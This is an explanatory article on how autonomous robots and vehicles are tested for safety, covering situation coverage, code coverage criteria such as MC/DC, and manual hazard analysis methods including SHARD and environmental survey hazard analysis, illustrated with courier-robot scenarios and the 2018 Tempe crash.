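# Coverage criteria for automated testing of autonomous systems, and the limits of manual hazard analysis

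## Autonomous systems, hazards, situations and simulated tests

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a self-driving car, delivery robot or drone, that senses, decides and acts in its surroundings without continuous human supervision. Before it goes into service, its developers try to find the circumstances in which it would hurt someone. One method is hazard analysis, a structured procedure in which people identify hazards, usually before anyone has built or tested the machine. Another is simulation, in which a computer runs the machine's software through many invented encounters. To judge whether the tests were enough, engineers use a coverage criterion, a rule that defines which elements the tests must exercise, such as lines of code or shapes of road junction, and measure the share exercised.

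*Situation coverage* (Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, 2015) describes two imaginary accidents that show why this is hard. In the first, a courier robot is carrying books and groceries through suburban streets, keeping to the speed limit and giving way to other drivers. A garish, noisy ice-cream van comes round the corner with an object on its roof that looks roughly like a surface-to-air missile or a tank gun. The robot swerves across the opposing lane and the grass verge and goes through a garden fence. It is badly damaged, but nobody is hurt.

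In the second scenario, another courier robot is driving along a fast city road in cold weather, watching for ice. Two cars crash ahead of it, starting a pile-up. To avoid the crash, the robot decides to leave the road and skid to a halt on the grass verge, just short of a crowd of children. It adjusts its driving for grass as its wheels reach the verge. But snow covers the verge, and the robot slides on towards the children with its brakes locked.

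A hazard is a condition of a system and its surroundings that can lead to harm. European law separates hazards caused by a malfunction from those that arise without one. The original text of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, puts false and missed detections, fog, rain, sunlight and foreseeable misuse in the second group. The hazards in both courier stories also belong in that group because no component failed in either.

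Neither encounter had anything to do with delivering parcels. Alexander and colleagues expect most of the difficult situations a robot faces to be like this, arising from the need to cope with its surroundings and stay safe. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) calls safety an invariant goal, one that the machine never completes and must respect at every moment. The machine must do this while controlling only some of what happens. A self-driving car, for example, sets its own speed and steering but can't control the weather or how pedestrians behave.

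### Scenes, situations and scenarios

Engineers long used the terms "scene", "situation" and "scenario" in conflicting senses. Ulbrich, Menzel and colleagues reviewed the competing definitions in *Defining and Substantiating the Terms Scene, Situation, and Scenario for Automated Driving* and proposed one for each term. A scene is a snapshot of the fixed scenery (lanes, fences and trees, but also weather and light), everything that moves or could move, the state and abilities of each actor, and the relations among them all. A scenario is a sequence of scenes over time, linked by actions and events, that follows one path through the tree of possible developments. In the second courier's scenario, the initial scene is the road before the crash, the crash is an event, the swerve is an action, and a later scene shows the robot sliding.

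"Situation" is used in two senses. Ulbrich and colleagues use it for whatever a machine has to take into account, from its own point of view, in choosing its next action. In their example, a cyclist on a physically separate bike lane is always part of the scene but is part of the car's situation only if the car plans to turn across that lane. Work on test coverage needs a wider sense, covering the arrangement of surroundings, other actors and the system's own condition that the system faces at a given time, whether or not it perceives them correctly. Alexander and colleagues want tests in the rain, with people in the way, with patchy contact with a supervisor, with a sticky wheel, and with all of those at once. In this wider sense, the second courier's situation included snow, though its own model of the world contained only grass.

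Manufacturers also have to state a system's operational design domain, which is the set of conditions they design it for. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of draft United Nations rules, lists what a manufacturer would have to describe: geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and the other road users the vehicle will meet. The courier's maker could exclude snow from the domain, but that would not have saved the children. The robot met the snow only when it left the road, and a robot that mistakes snow for grass cannot tell that it has left its domain.

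### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) phrases this as "are we building the system right?" Validation checks the specification itself, by asking whether a system that met every written requirement would be safe in the real world.

The answers can differ because safety requirements come in layers. The top layer is a rule about harm, such as that the robot must not touch a person while moving faster than a set speed. Programmers cannot implement that rule directly, so engineers derive more detailed requirements from it. In an example from Alexander and colleagues, a robot on course to collide in two seconds with a solid object that it may not damage must send a maximum-braking command to every wheel motor within 0.1 seconds of detecting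 the object.

The courier on the snow could have fully met that requirement, since its brakes were locked. A tester who checked only for the braking command would record a pass, but the robot would still hit the children, because whoever wrote the requirement assumed a surface on which braking stops a vehicle. Alexander and colleagues therefore class the case as a failure of validation. Snow was missing from the requirements, so tests of conformity to them did not cover it.

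The ice-cream van case is harder to classify. If the designers specified that the robot should flee from anything shaped like a weapon, the robot met its specification, but the specification was wrong. If they specified that it should flee only from real weapons, its recognition software violated the specification, and verification might have caught the error.

Engineers know what harm looks like, but they lack a list of the events that can lead to it, some of which are strange. Alexander and colleagues imagine a car that cannot tell people from lifelike statues and so, in a skid, hits one pedestrian to avoid knocking over three mannequins. It seems unlikely that anyone would write a requirement about mannequins before seeing something like this happen. Engineers can see such events cheaply in simulation.

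### One simulated test, step by step

In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted rules that require manufacturers to demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, as UN News (2026) reported. A draft UN Regulation on approving vehicles with automated driving systems will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months of 30 July 2026, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026).

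Suppose the courier's developers had run the snow case as a test. A generator, a program that produces test situations, would set up the initial scene: a fast road, freezing air, a verge under snow, a crowd of children beyond it, and two cars about to collide. The courier's real driving software would then control a simulated courier. That courier is the system under test, the one whose behaviour the test examines, and the other actors create the situation it must respond to. In simulation standards, such as ASAM's *Terms and definitions*, the vehicle the software controls is the "ego vehicle".

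The simulator then repeats a short cycle many times a second. It calculates what the courier's sensors would register and passes this to the driving software, which sends back steering and braking commands. The simulator computes how the wheels respond on the surface beneath them and moves every other actor forward one step.

Ulbrich and colleagues call this closed-loop testing, because each response by the software changes the scenes that follow. In an open-loop test, engineers present a situation and record the response without feeding it back. An open-loop test of the snow case might show a sensible decision to leave the road, but only a closed-loop test could show the skid that follows.

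At the end of the run, a checker program compares what happened with a pass/fail rule. Alexander and colleagues want that rule to come from the top layer (no contact with a person above the set speed) and not from the derived requirements, which may be wrong. The checker can read the true position of every child, while the courier's driving software works from simulated sensor data. Ulbrich and colleagues point out that a description of a scene can be complete and certain only in a simulated world. In this run, the checker finds contact above the permitted speed and records a failure.

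Simulated testing can miss a hazard if the rule or the simulator is incomplete. The ice-cream van run passes the same checker because the robot wrecked a fence and itself but touched nobody. To catch that behaviour, the developers need another rule, about property or about leaving the road without cause, or a run in which someone happens to be standing behind the fence. If the people who built the simulator also forgot snow, the generator never puts it on the verge, so the simulated wheels grip and the courier stops short of the children every time.

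### Coverage of code, and what it misses

Programmers have measured test coverage for decades, mostly on the code itself. Here is a five-line program that picks a courier's speed in kilometres per hour from two readings, each either true or false:

```
1  function target_speed(wet, icy):
2      speed = 50
3      if wet or icy:
4          speed = 20
5      return speed
```

Statement coverage measures whether the tests have run every line. A single test with *wet* true and *icy* false is enough, because the program runs all five lines and returns 20. But this test doesn't check the speed on dry roads, so a broken program that returned 20 in all weather would also pass.

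Branch coverage, which aviation documents call decision coverage, requires tests in which each decision is true and tests in which it is false. The decision here is the whole expression "wet or icy". A second test with both readings false makes the decision false, and the program returns 50. The two tests run every branch, but neither sets *icy* to true, so both would still pass if a programmer had left *icy* out of line 3.

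Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) closes that gap by requiring tests to show that each condition in a decision, here *wet* and *icy*, can independently change the outcome. This requires a third test, with *wet* false and *icy* true. It differs only in *icy* from the test in which both are false, and the speed drops from 50 to 20. Comparing the first test with the one in which both are false shows the same effect for *wet*.

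| Criterion | Tests, as (wet, icy) | A faulty line 3 that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | (true, false) | a condition that is always true |
| Branch coverage | (true, false), (false, false) | "if wet" |
| MC/DC | (true, false), (false, true), (false, false) | "if wet or icy, but not both" |
| Every combination | all four | none |

The criterion in the last row appears the most thorough but is seldom practical, because a decision with *n* inputs has 2ⁿ combinations to test. MC/DC generally needs at least *n* + 1 tests, as Hayhurst and colleagues explain. For ten inputs, that means 1,024 combinations, compared with a minimum of 11 tests for MC/DC.

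In aviation, the coverage that software needs depends on how dangerous its failure would be. Under DO-178B, the software standard that Hayhurst and colleagues describe, a safety assessment gives each piece of software a level. Levels A to C need statement coverage, levels A and B also need decision coverage, and only level A, for software whose failure could prevent a safe flight and landing, needs MC/DC. The successor standard, DO-178C, keeps the MC/DC requirement. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C as one way among others to show that airborne software complies with the regulations. The standard is not itself law, but a developer who chooses it should meet every objective for the software's level.

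DO-178B also requires developers to write their tests from the requirements and only then measure how much of the code those tests ran. Code that the tests did not run points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or code that should not be there. Hayhurst and colleagues insist that coverage is a measure and not a way of testing. They quote official guidance that tests written from the code cannot reveal a requirement that the code never implemented.

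Suppose the courier is on snow and its sensors report neither water nor ice. Both inputs are then false, and *target_speed* returns 50. The three MC/DC tests all passed, and the fourth combination of inputs would pass too. A coverage tool reports 100 per cent because the program has no line or input for snow that the tests could have missed. Alexander and colleagues make the same objection to testing a robot in every circumstance that its software treats differently. Testers who cover dry, wet and icy weather may never learn that the software does not handle a fourth kind sensibly.

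Measuring requirements coverage would not help here, because no requirement mentions snow. To identify snow as a hazard, someone has to start from the system's surroundings. Analysts can do that by hand, as in environmental survey hazard analysis. Alternatively, engineers can measure the share of a defined set of situations in which they have tested the system, which Alexander and colleagues call situation coverage.

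## How an environmental survey hazard analysis is done

Environmental survey hazard analysis (ESHA) grew out of older methods in which a team goes through a design part by part and asks what could go wrong. The team applies prompts called guidewords, such as "more" or "late", to each part so that it considers each kind of failure. ESHA works the same way but applies the guidewords to the machine's surroundings.

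### HAZOP, FMEA and SHARD

Engineers in the chemical industry devised the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) for plants that process materials continuously. A team of specialists takes each important quantity at the boundary of the system, such as flow, pressure or temperature, and pairs it with each guideword. "More" pressure means high pressure, "no" pressure means a vacuum, and "reverse" flow means the fluid is running backwards. The team skips pairs that make no sense.

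For each remaining pair, the team works out the deviation's possible causes and consequences. Seward, Bradley and Margrave (1994), who wanted to make a robot excavator safe on building sites, explain in *Hazard Analysis Techniques for Mobile Construction Robots* that the team discards deviations with unrealistic causes or trivial consequences and treats the rest as potential hazards. The designers then try to eliminate or at least reduce these hazards. How well this works depends on the accuracy of the drawings and the expertise of the team.

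Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from components, and engineers usually do it later, once they have a detailed design. They list the ways each component can fail, the probable effect of each failure on the whole machine, and its possible causes. An extended version, FMECA, also scores each failure from 1 to 10 for its probability (P), its seriousness (S) and the difficulty of detecting its onset (D). Multiplying the scores gives a criticality rating:

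C = P × S × D

Suppose a robot's brakes seldom fail (P = 2), but a failure could kill someone (S = 10) and gives little warning (D = 8). The rating is 160. A gripper slips often (P = 6), but the slips are harmless (S = 2) and easy to see (D = 2), so its rating is 24. The engineers therefore work on the brakes first. Seward and colleagues point out that this technique finds only accidents caused by failures, not those caused by incorrect requirements. It would have missed the courier robot's slide on snow, because the brakes were working.

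Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), from the University of York, adapts HAZOP to computer systems. Its guidewords come from a survey of past computer and software failures and describe how a service that one part of a system provides can go wrong. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) lists six guidewords, two each for whether the service happens, when it happens and what values it delivers.

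SHARD was applied to a design for a robot waiter at Bristol Robotics Laboratory. One of the waiter's tasks, "Pick Up Drink", was to take the requested drink from the bar table and put it in a storage compartment inside the robot. In the table below, the example for "omission" comes from the worksheet for that analysis, and the other five are invented to show how the guidewords work.

| Guideword | Meaning | Example for "Pick Up Drink" |
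|---|---|---|
| Omission | The service does not happen when it should | The arm fails to move |
| Commission | The service happens when it should not | The arm reaches for a cup that nobody has ordered |
| Early | The service happens too soon | The arm swings out before the robot has stopped at the bar |
| Late | The service happens too late | The gripper closes after the arm has started to lift |
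| Coarse | A value is plainly wrong, outside the legal range | The controller sends the arm to a point beyond its reach |
| Subtle | A value is legal but wrong | The arm goes to a point two centimetres to the left of the cup |

The team judged that an arm that fails to move has no effect on safety, because the customer only goes without a drink. An arm that drives into the table is worse, since it can damage itself and the table and knock over other drinks. The team traced this failure to possible faults in the controller, the sensors, the robot's internal map of the table and cups, or the arm's motors. From this they derived the safety requirement that the robot must have proximity sensors around its arm to detect a coming collision with a table. They also considered that if a storage door fails to open, the arm could smash into it and leave sharp pieces on the floor.

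Engineers still use SHARD on new robots. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) applies it to MammoBot, a pair of robot arms that hold patients with reduced upper-body strength in position for a breast X-ray. The team used a version with five guidewords, in which "value" covers any wrong value, whether coarse or subtle. They also reworded the definitions for robots, so that "commission" covers a robot that starts to move without a command. They combined SHARD with a second method that examines unsafe control actions. Many of the hazards they found came from mistimed actions and from people misreading what the system was doing, not from broken components.

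Guidewords about failure can therefore lead analysts to more than broken parts, but only if their model includes the people and actions concerned. Stefanakos and colleagues drew up their model of the procedure with clinicians and patient representatives, so it included the patient and the radiographer from the start. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) describes an analyst who worked from software diagrams of a robot and never used the guideword "less than", meaning a message sent less often than intended, because the diagrams did not specify how often any message should be sent.

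### The robot waiter

The Bristol team ran into the same limit in 2011. They had been helping to write ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots, and wanted to find more entries for its list of common hazards. They also wanted to see whether methods from conventional industry would work on an autonomous machine.

The analysts began by breaking the robot waiter's job into tasks and sub-tasks: wait for a customer, take the order, fetch the drink, deliver it, and ask whether everything is satisfactory. They added tasks for possible problems, such as a missing drink or a customer who has left. They also wrote down their assumptions. The robot would have one arm and carry drinks in lidded cups or plastic bottles. It could work in a restaurant, a bar, a home, a laboratory lounge or a conference hall, but always on a single flat floor without stairs.

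The six authors then held six analysis sessions between April and June 2011, applying SHARD's guidewords to one task at a time. They didn't apply every guideword to every part of the design because this kind of analysis takes a lot of time. The results looked much like those for any other machine and included useful safety requirements, such as the one for proximity sensors.

But the team kept moving away from the guidewords in their discussions, because they could not judge how bad a failure would be until they knew what the robot might run into. In their example, a robot crosses a room too fast because of a motor failure or a control error. If it hits a chair, the chair falls over, but if it could hit a child, the designers may need to add a safety feature to prevent that. The guidewords "early" and "omission" helped the team work out why the robot might be going too fast, but not who or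 what might be in the room.

Dogramadzi and colleagues concluded that the guidewords were effective at finding a wide range of internal errors but did not help identify what was outside the robot. The guidewords led the team only to outside things already in the task list, such as customers, drinks and the bar table. Harper and Caleb-Solly (2021), in *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, later gave examples of what else a robot waiter might meet in a café, such as holes in the floor, children who are not there to order drinks, pets, and guide dogs. No task in the 2011 design mentioned any of these, so the team had nothing to apply a guideword to.

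Dogramadzi and colleagues found the same gap in other groups' hazard analyses. The published analysis of the RobuWalker, a robot that helps people stand up and walk, recorded no hazards from unrelated things that might be in its way, even though the robot crosses the room by itself when someone calls it from a chair. A HAZOP study of a therapeutic robot for disabled children had the same omission. The researchers worried that a set of guidewords like SHARD's or HAZOP's looks complete, and that a manufacturer who had worked through all of it might wrongly believe the hazard assessment was complete too.

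### Mission and non-mission tasks

The team explained that they had listed only the tasks the robot needed to do its job, such as serving a customer. They called these mission tasks. A robot also has to do many other things to avoid causing an accident where it works, such as steering round a guide dog asleep under a table, and the team called these non-mission tasks. An encounter with something that isn't part of the assigned job, such as the dog, is a non-mission interaction. Such encounters are reasonably foreseeable, but designers don't expect any particular one to happen often.

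So many non-mission interactions came up in the sessions that the team suspected they might account for most of what an autonomous robot has to be able to do. The team suggested that the need to handle these interactions separates autonomous machines from automatic ones. An automatic machine also works without anyone at the controls, but its designers make no provision for non-mission interactions. People prevent those interactions by restricting where the machine works or by supervising it. The team's examples are industrial machines and driverless railways. A robot waiter in a café and a rover on another planet work unsupervised in places that nobody has prepared for them, so they have to deal with whatever is there.

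On this view, a machine is more autonomous the more non-mission interactions it must handle without human help or a prepared environment. Autonomy therefore depends partly on where people use the machine. If a café owner put its robot waiter behind a barrier and banned dogs and children, the robot would become less autonomous even though its software stayed the same.

This distinction is also why the extra analysis is a large job. Dogramadzi and colleagues expected the search for non-mission interactions to become the main part of designing a robot, and to make an autonomous machine more expensive to develop than an automatic one with a human supervisor. They proposed doing this search before the usual analysis of internal failures, using their method, ESHA.

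### How ESHA divides up the surroundings

British law shaped the method. It requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and if a product hurts someone, its manufacturer may need to show objectively that the harm was not foreseeable. A list of every object a robot might encounter would be endless, so Dogramadzi and colleagues looked for a limited set of categories that would cover everything and left the analysts to think of examples in each.

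They chose to classify things by how a robot's sensors would perceive them, mainly by their shape and movement. Harper and Caleb-Solly reason that an open environment has no edge from which to start a complete description, so the only boundary available is the robot's own. Whatever reaches the sensors across that boundary has some shape, even if nobody predicted what it would be.

The resulting scheme has three classes. Most of the examples in the table come from a list a student drew up for a guide robot in a care home.

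| Class | Category (used as a guideword) | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental features | Terrain areas | Corridors, lifts, kitchens |
| | Terrain surfaces | Carpet, polished tiles, varnished wood |
| | Terrain features | Walls, sliding doors, full-height mirrors |
| | Ambient conditions | Daylight, heat, humidity, draughts |
| | Other features | Anything in the background that fits none of the above |
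| Obstacles and simple objects | Point obstacles | Lamps, loudspeakers |
| | Linear obstacles | Cables, doorsteps, the edges of holes |
| | Surface obstacles | Spilt water, marbles on the floor, wall pictures |
| | Volumetric obstacles: fixed, movable or moving | Heavy bookcases, wheelchairs, rolling balls |
| Agents | Automatic systems | Automatic machines that perform only mission tasks |
| | Autonomous systems and other robots | Cleaning robots, other guide robots |
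| | Animals | Cats, guide dogs, birds |
| | Humans | Residents, visitors, children playing with the robot |

Environmental features are the background. Obstacles and simple objects are separate things within it that have no purpose of their own, even if they move. Agents move with a purpose. For example, a ball rolling across a corridor is a simple object, and the child running after it is an agent.

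The scheme classifies objects by how sensors detect them, so some entries look odd at first. The student listed a vacuum cleaner as a point obstacle because it makes noise, and a cooker because it gives off smells. A microphone or chemical sensor could register each as a single point source, whatever its physical size.

### The argument that nothing is left out

Dogramadzi and colleagues argue in steps that the scheme is complete. Everything in the surroundings is either part of the background or an object within it. Every object looks to the robot like a point, a line, a surface or a volume (zero, one, two or three dimensions). Each object is also either stationary or moving. A stationary object is either fixed or movable by the robot or someone else, and a moving object moves either with a purpose or without one. The alternatives at each step are meant to cover every possibility, so the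 scheme should include anything the robot could meet.

Unlike the other categories, those for the background are not guaranteed to be complete. The team divided environmental features into areas, surfaces, terrain features and ambient conditions, reasoning that a robot will see the world as one or more areas, each with a type of surface, some features and some conditions. This description is sensible, but logic does not rule out a fifth kind of background feature in the way that geometry rules out a fifth kind of shape. The team therefore added a category for "other features". They acknowledge that it gives analysts no positive guidance; it is there to remind them to look for exceptions.

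The categories were also supposed to be mutually exclusive, but in practice they overlap. At a workshop in 2011, researchers new to the method applied it to a search-and-rescue robot and entered stairs as an area, a surface and a linear obstacle. The overlap makes the analysis take longer but does little harm to safety, since a hazard that appears three times is unlikely to be missed.

A more serious difficulty is that a complete set of categories doesn't give a complete list of hazards. The snow that the courier robot couldn't handle would come under the guideword "terrain surfaces". That guideword would have made the designers ask which surfaces the robot might have to drive on, which is more than SHARD would have done, but one of them would still have had to think of snow. Dogramadzi and colleagues accept this. They also admit that their choice of categories is arbitrary and that only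 use can show whether it helps people think. Harper and Caleb-Solly go further and call the original guidewords an informal model without objective proof of completeness. They hoped to fix this with a formal classification of the kinds of things that exist.

### The checklist and the worksheet

Analysts carry out an ESHA with a checklist and a worksheet. The checklist has three parts, one for each class, and each part is a series of steps written as questions. The analysts first use the categories to find things the robot might meet, with a list of examples to start them off. They then consider how the robot might interact with each one, including in ways unrelated to its mission, and whether the interaction could cause harm. For each hazard, they look for measures that would remove it or reduce the risk.

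They record the results in a worksheet with seven columns:

1. a reference number
2. the object, meaning the environmental feature, obstacle or agent
3. the details of the interaction in normal operation
4. the type of interaction failure, or a keyword for it
5. the details of that failure
6. the consequence
7. the safety measures

An environmental survey worksheet begins with something outside the robot, whereas a SHARD worksheet begins with one of the robot's parts or tasks. Failures first appear in the fourth column, which describes how the robot's interaction with that thing could go wrong. At the search-and-rescue workshop, the researchers used keywords such as "failure to interact", "too little interaction" and "too much interaction". For a burning room, they took "too little" to mean that the robot does not get close enough to the fire and "too much" to mean that it drives into the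 fire. Both can happen without any part of the robot breaking.

### One row, from the staircase to the safety measures

The guide robot was the subject of a master's dissertation at Bristol in 2012. A resident of a care home calls the robot, tells it where to go, and walks there with one hand on top of it. The robot senses from the touch of the hand whether the person is keeping up. The student who analysed it drew up the list of features by brainstorming, without surveying a real care home.

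One feature on the list was a staircase. In the column for normal interaction, the student noted that the robot has wheels and cannot climb stairs, so it should recognise them as a wall. The student listed the failure as the robot not noticing the stairs, and wrote under details that it tries to carry on forwards.

The student then listed the consequences. The robot may fall down the stairs and damage itself and other property, or it may hit the user. If it gets stuck with its wheels still spinning, the wheels may burn someone who touches them. The list omits the most obvious danger, that a frail person with a hand on the robot might follow it down the stairs. Dogramadzi and colleagues recommend that a team with expert knowledge of the setting do the analysis, and they acknowledge that an expert might dispute some of the student's assumptions.

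The safety measures come in three groups, following the practice behind international robot standards:

- **Inherent measures** work passively, like soft materials or a weak motor. For the staircase, the student suggested safer materials for the wheels, a robot taller than a stair, soft covers on the stair edges, a warning sign, a baby gate at the start of the stairs, and a care home without stairs.
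- **Safeguards** are active functions of the robot. Here they include an automatic protective stop, a sensor that points at the floor, sensors that scan the terrain ahead, a bumper underneath to detect contact with a stair, and a compass sensor to detect that the robot is falling.
- **Instructions** are for hazards that designers cannot deal with in the machine. Users would learn that the robot cannot climb stairs.

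Several of these measures change the building rather than the robot. Dogramadzi and colleagues define inherent measures as properties of the robot, so the gate, the sign and the home without stairs do not really belong in that group. The gate and the stair-free home also reduce the robot's autonomy as the team defines it, because they remove a non-mission interaction that the robot would otherwise have to handle. That may well be the right decision for a care home, where a gate is cheap and a fall could kill someone. It does not work for a courier robot on public streets, because its designers cannot fence off every flight of steps.

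If the designers choose the floor sensor, it becomes a requirement in the robot's specification and then a component in its design. The sensor can fail, so analysts can apply SHARD to it too and ask what happens if its warning is missing, late or subtly wrong as the robot approaches the stairs.

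## What manual hazard analysis finds and what it misses

Dogramadzi and colleagues tried ESHA on three robots in 2011 and 2012. The trials were small, and none covered a whole application. They show how people use the method, but not what share of the hazards it finds.

### Three small trials

The first two trials took place at a workshop in Bristol in September 2011, where people other than the method's developers used it for the first time. A group of four spent less than two hours on the robot waiter. They noted that it could slip on spilt liquid or broken glass and fall over, and that the liquid or glass could also make it lose track of its position. They also listed a doorstep, where the robot might fall and hit someone, or damage its sensors and become dangerous later. The robot's designers had assumed a flat floor, which ruled out the doorstep hazard.

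The group had more trouble with the form. They found the column for the details of each failure hard to fill, so they left it out, and they needed the authors' help to finish. One session became so disorderly that the authors worried the group would overlook parts of the analysis. The authors still judged the exercise effective, because the group had produced many safety requirements and would clearly have produced more with more time.

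Other participants analysed the search-and-rescue robot. They had no training in hazard analysis, and neither the researchers nor their supervisors knew enough about rescue work to be confident about its hazards. The participants imagined the robot driving over a sheer drop and landing on people below. Their remedies included several kinds of terrain scanner, hooks on the back to catch the ground, and an explosive bolt to anchor the robot as it went over. Their published notes end at the category for surface obstacles, before the one for people and other agents. Participants said the method had made them consider issues they might otherwise have missed.

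In the third trial, in 2012, the student analysed the care-home guide robot without a site visit. Fellow students and supervisors joined several sessions. The list of surroundings even included fire sprinklers, leaking gas and salty sea air, but only some of the items became worksheets. This was still the most extensive use of ESHA up to then. Dogramadzi and colleagues warn against treating such a list as complete enough for a commercial product without surveying a real care home.

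Nobody in these trials compared the worksheets with an independent list of hazards or with accident records. The researchers planned a full analysis of one application, which would test their claim that the method can identify all reasonably foreseeable hazards. Seven years later, Harper and Caleb-Solly still described the method's applications so far as small or partial. People at later workshops generally liked the method, but most were academic researchers and students, not safety engineers.

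Dogramadzi and colleagues believe that, for a simple robot with a few tasks in predictable places, ESHA can support a claim that the designers took all reasonably foreseeable steps to identify hazards. As tasks and environments multiply, so do the non-mission interactions, and finding them all by hand becomes "prohibitively expensive", so the designers of a more sophisticated robot could not credibly make the same claim. The researchers suggest that such a robot will have to do part of the analysis itself, by detecting unfamiliar things in service and working out how to behave safely around them.

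### From categories to instances

Manual hazard analysis has limits besides its cost. The guidewords name only categories, so the analysts must still think of the specific things in each one. The example of the two courier robots shows how much depends on the analysts.

Several guidewords could lead a team to the hazard in the snow case. Besides using "terrain surfaces", they might list the verge under "terrain areas", freezing air under "ambient conditions" and children beside the road under "humans". Once someone has written "snow on the verge" in a row, the remaining columns prompt the team to identify the failure (the robot does not notice the change of surface), the consequence (a skid) and a possible safety measure (treating any unrecognised surface as slippery). That measure would help even if nobody had foreseen the pile-up that drove the robot off the road.

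The ice-cream van is harder to anticipate. A team would list vans as things to avoid hitting, but this van is dangerous because its ornament resembles a missile. ESHA's shape categories are too coarse to separate the two, since both are volumes. The workshop keyword "too much interaction" might lead someone to ask what could make the courier overreact to a van, but only if that person knew that the software contained a panic manoeuvre. SHARD would probably work better, because an analyst who applied "commission" to that manoeuvre would consider the courier fleeing when there was no threat, without having to think of ice-cream vans.

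ESHA therefore seems better suited to finding physical dangers in the surroundings than harmless things that the machine misreads. Finding those requires knowing how the software works as well as what is on the street.

### How fast combinations multiply

An ESHA worksheet has a row for each thing in the surroundings, but accidents often need several things at once. Suppose the courier's analysts list six surfaces, five kinds of weather, four levels of light, eight kinds of road user and five manoeuvres. They have 28 entries to consider one at a time. Taking one from each list gives

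6 × 5 × 4 × 8 × 5 = 4,800 combinations.

At five minutes each, the separate entries take 2 hours 20 minutes and the combinations take 400 hours. Adding a list of three robot conditions (working normally, sticky wheel, out of contact with its supervisor) raises the number of entries by three, to 31, but triples the number of combinations to 14,400, which take 1,200 hours. Each new list multiplies the number of combinations by the number of items in the list.

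Analysts can skip most combinations, and the snow case shows that one good row may be enough. But they have to judge which conditions make each other worse. Low sun might delay when the courier sees a cyclist, and wet leaves might lengthen its braking distance. If the courier has enough margin for either condition but not both, each will look acceptable in its own row.

Harper and Caleb-Solly report that users of ESHA noticed this problem. Their example is a catalogue of all the roads that someone could build from junctions, bends and straight sections. The catalogue may be endless even though it uses only a few kinds of parts.

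### What the team knows

Dogramadzi and colleagues say the guide robot study could go ahead because most people know what homes are like. The search-and-rescue study ran into difficulty because the team was unfamiliar with rescue work. Both studies had the same guidewords available, so the difference came from what the analysts knew about each setting.

The usual remedy is to bring in people who know the setting, but this works less well when the use is new. Alexander and colleagues expect autonomous robots to do new jobs, such as crawling through earthquake rubble to find survivors or watching the ground from high altitude for very long periods. An experienced firefighter knows how buildings collapse but may not know how a robot will misjudge the rubble.

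ESHA's reliance on the team also weakens it as legal evidence. Harper and Caleb-Solly explain that a developer defending its safety work in court cannot cite the quality of the people who did it. ESHA can provide objective evidence that a team considered every category, but whether the entries under each category are good enough still depends on who wrote them.

### When analysts share the designers' assumptions

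Even an expert team may overlook the same things the designers did. Alexander and colleagues see potential in ESHA but doubt that a manual method alone can overcome the testers' assumptions about what a robot will find challenging. They cite a 1986 paper by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*.

Engineers had hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write several versions of a program and combining their outputs by vote. This works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson had students at two universities, working separately, write 27 programs from one specification for a simplified missile-defence problem, then ran every program on a million test inputs. Most of the programs were very reliable, but at least two failed together on 1,255 inputs, and as many as eight did on a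 few inputs. Independent failures would have coincided far less often.

Hazard analysis raises a similar worry, because the analysts may overlook the same hazards as the designers. Suppose a robot has 100 hazards, and the designers and the analysts each overlook ten. If their oversights are independent, about one hazard escapes both groups. If they overlook the same ten, the analysis finds none of the hazards the designers missed. Knight and Leveson's result is a reason to expect more than one hazard to escape both groups, but it can't be used to estimate how many.

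Hazard analysts may be more or less independent of a robot's designers than Knight and Leveson's programmers were of each other. All 27 programs came from the same specification, while ESHA analysts deliberately start from the robot's surroundings, as with the waiter's doorstep, which should make their mistakes less like the designers'. However, the Bristol workshop showed that analysts need to know what the robot is for before they can tell which surroundings matter, so they begin with some of the designers' assumptions. In the original sessions on the robot waiter, the six people who analysed the design had also designed it, so analysts and designers were less separate than Knight and Leveson's programmers. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment on hazard analysts, which would be difficult without a complete list of hazards to check their results against.

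People can also catch their own assumptions. The designers of the search-and-rescue robot first assumed that a rescuer handing it a piece of rubble would know what size its gripper could hold. Dogramadzi and colleagues describe how the designers then realised that a tired rescuer might pick up the wrong size, and that the robot would need software to check each piece.

### The Tempe crash

Leaving an ordinary situation out of a design can be fatal. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its design did not include pedestrians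 who cross outside a crossing. Each time the classification changed, the software dropped the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

Herzberg's crossing was an ordinary hazard. An ESHA team would list pedestrians under "humans" and then consider how the car might meet them, including in ways unrelated to its route. Someone crossing in the wrong place would be one of the first cases they identified. Herzberg and her bicycle also fit two ESHA categories, a human and a movable object. Recording both on a worksheet takes a little extra time, but in Uber's software the changes of category contributed to the failure to predict her path.

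This is easy to say in hindsight, and the missing situation was only part of the cause. In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues quote the NTSB's findings, which begin with the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. The NTSB also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures" and its poor oversight of its operators. A better hazard analysis might have led Uber to account for the pedestrian in the design, but the operator was supposed to guard against whatever the design had missed.

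### A formal ontology, to show where the gaps are

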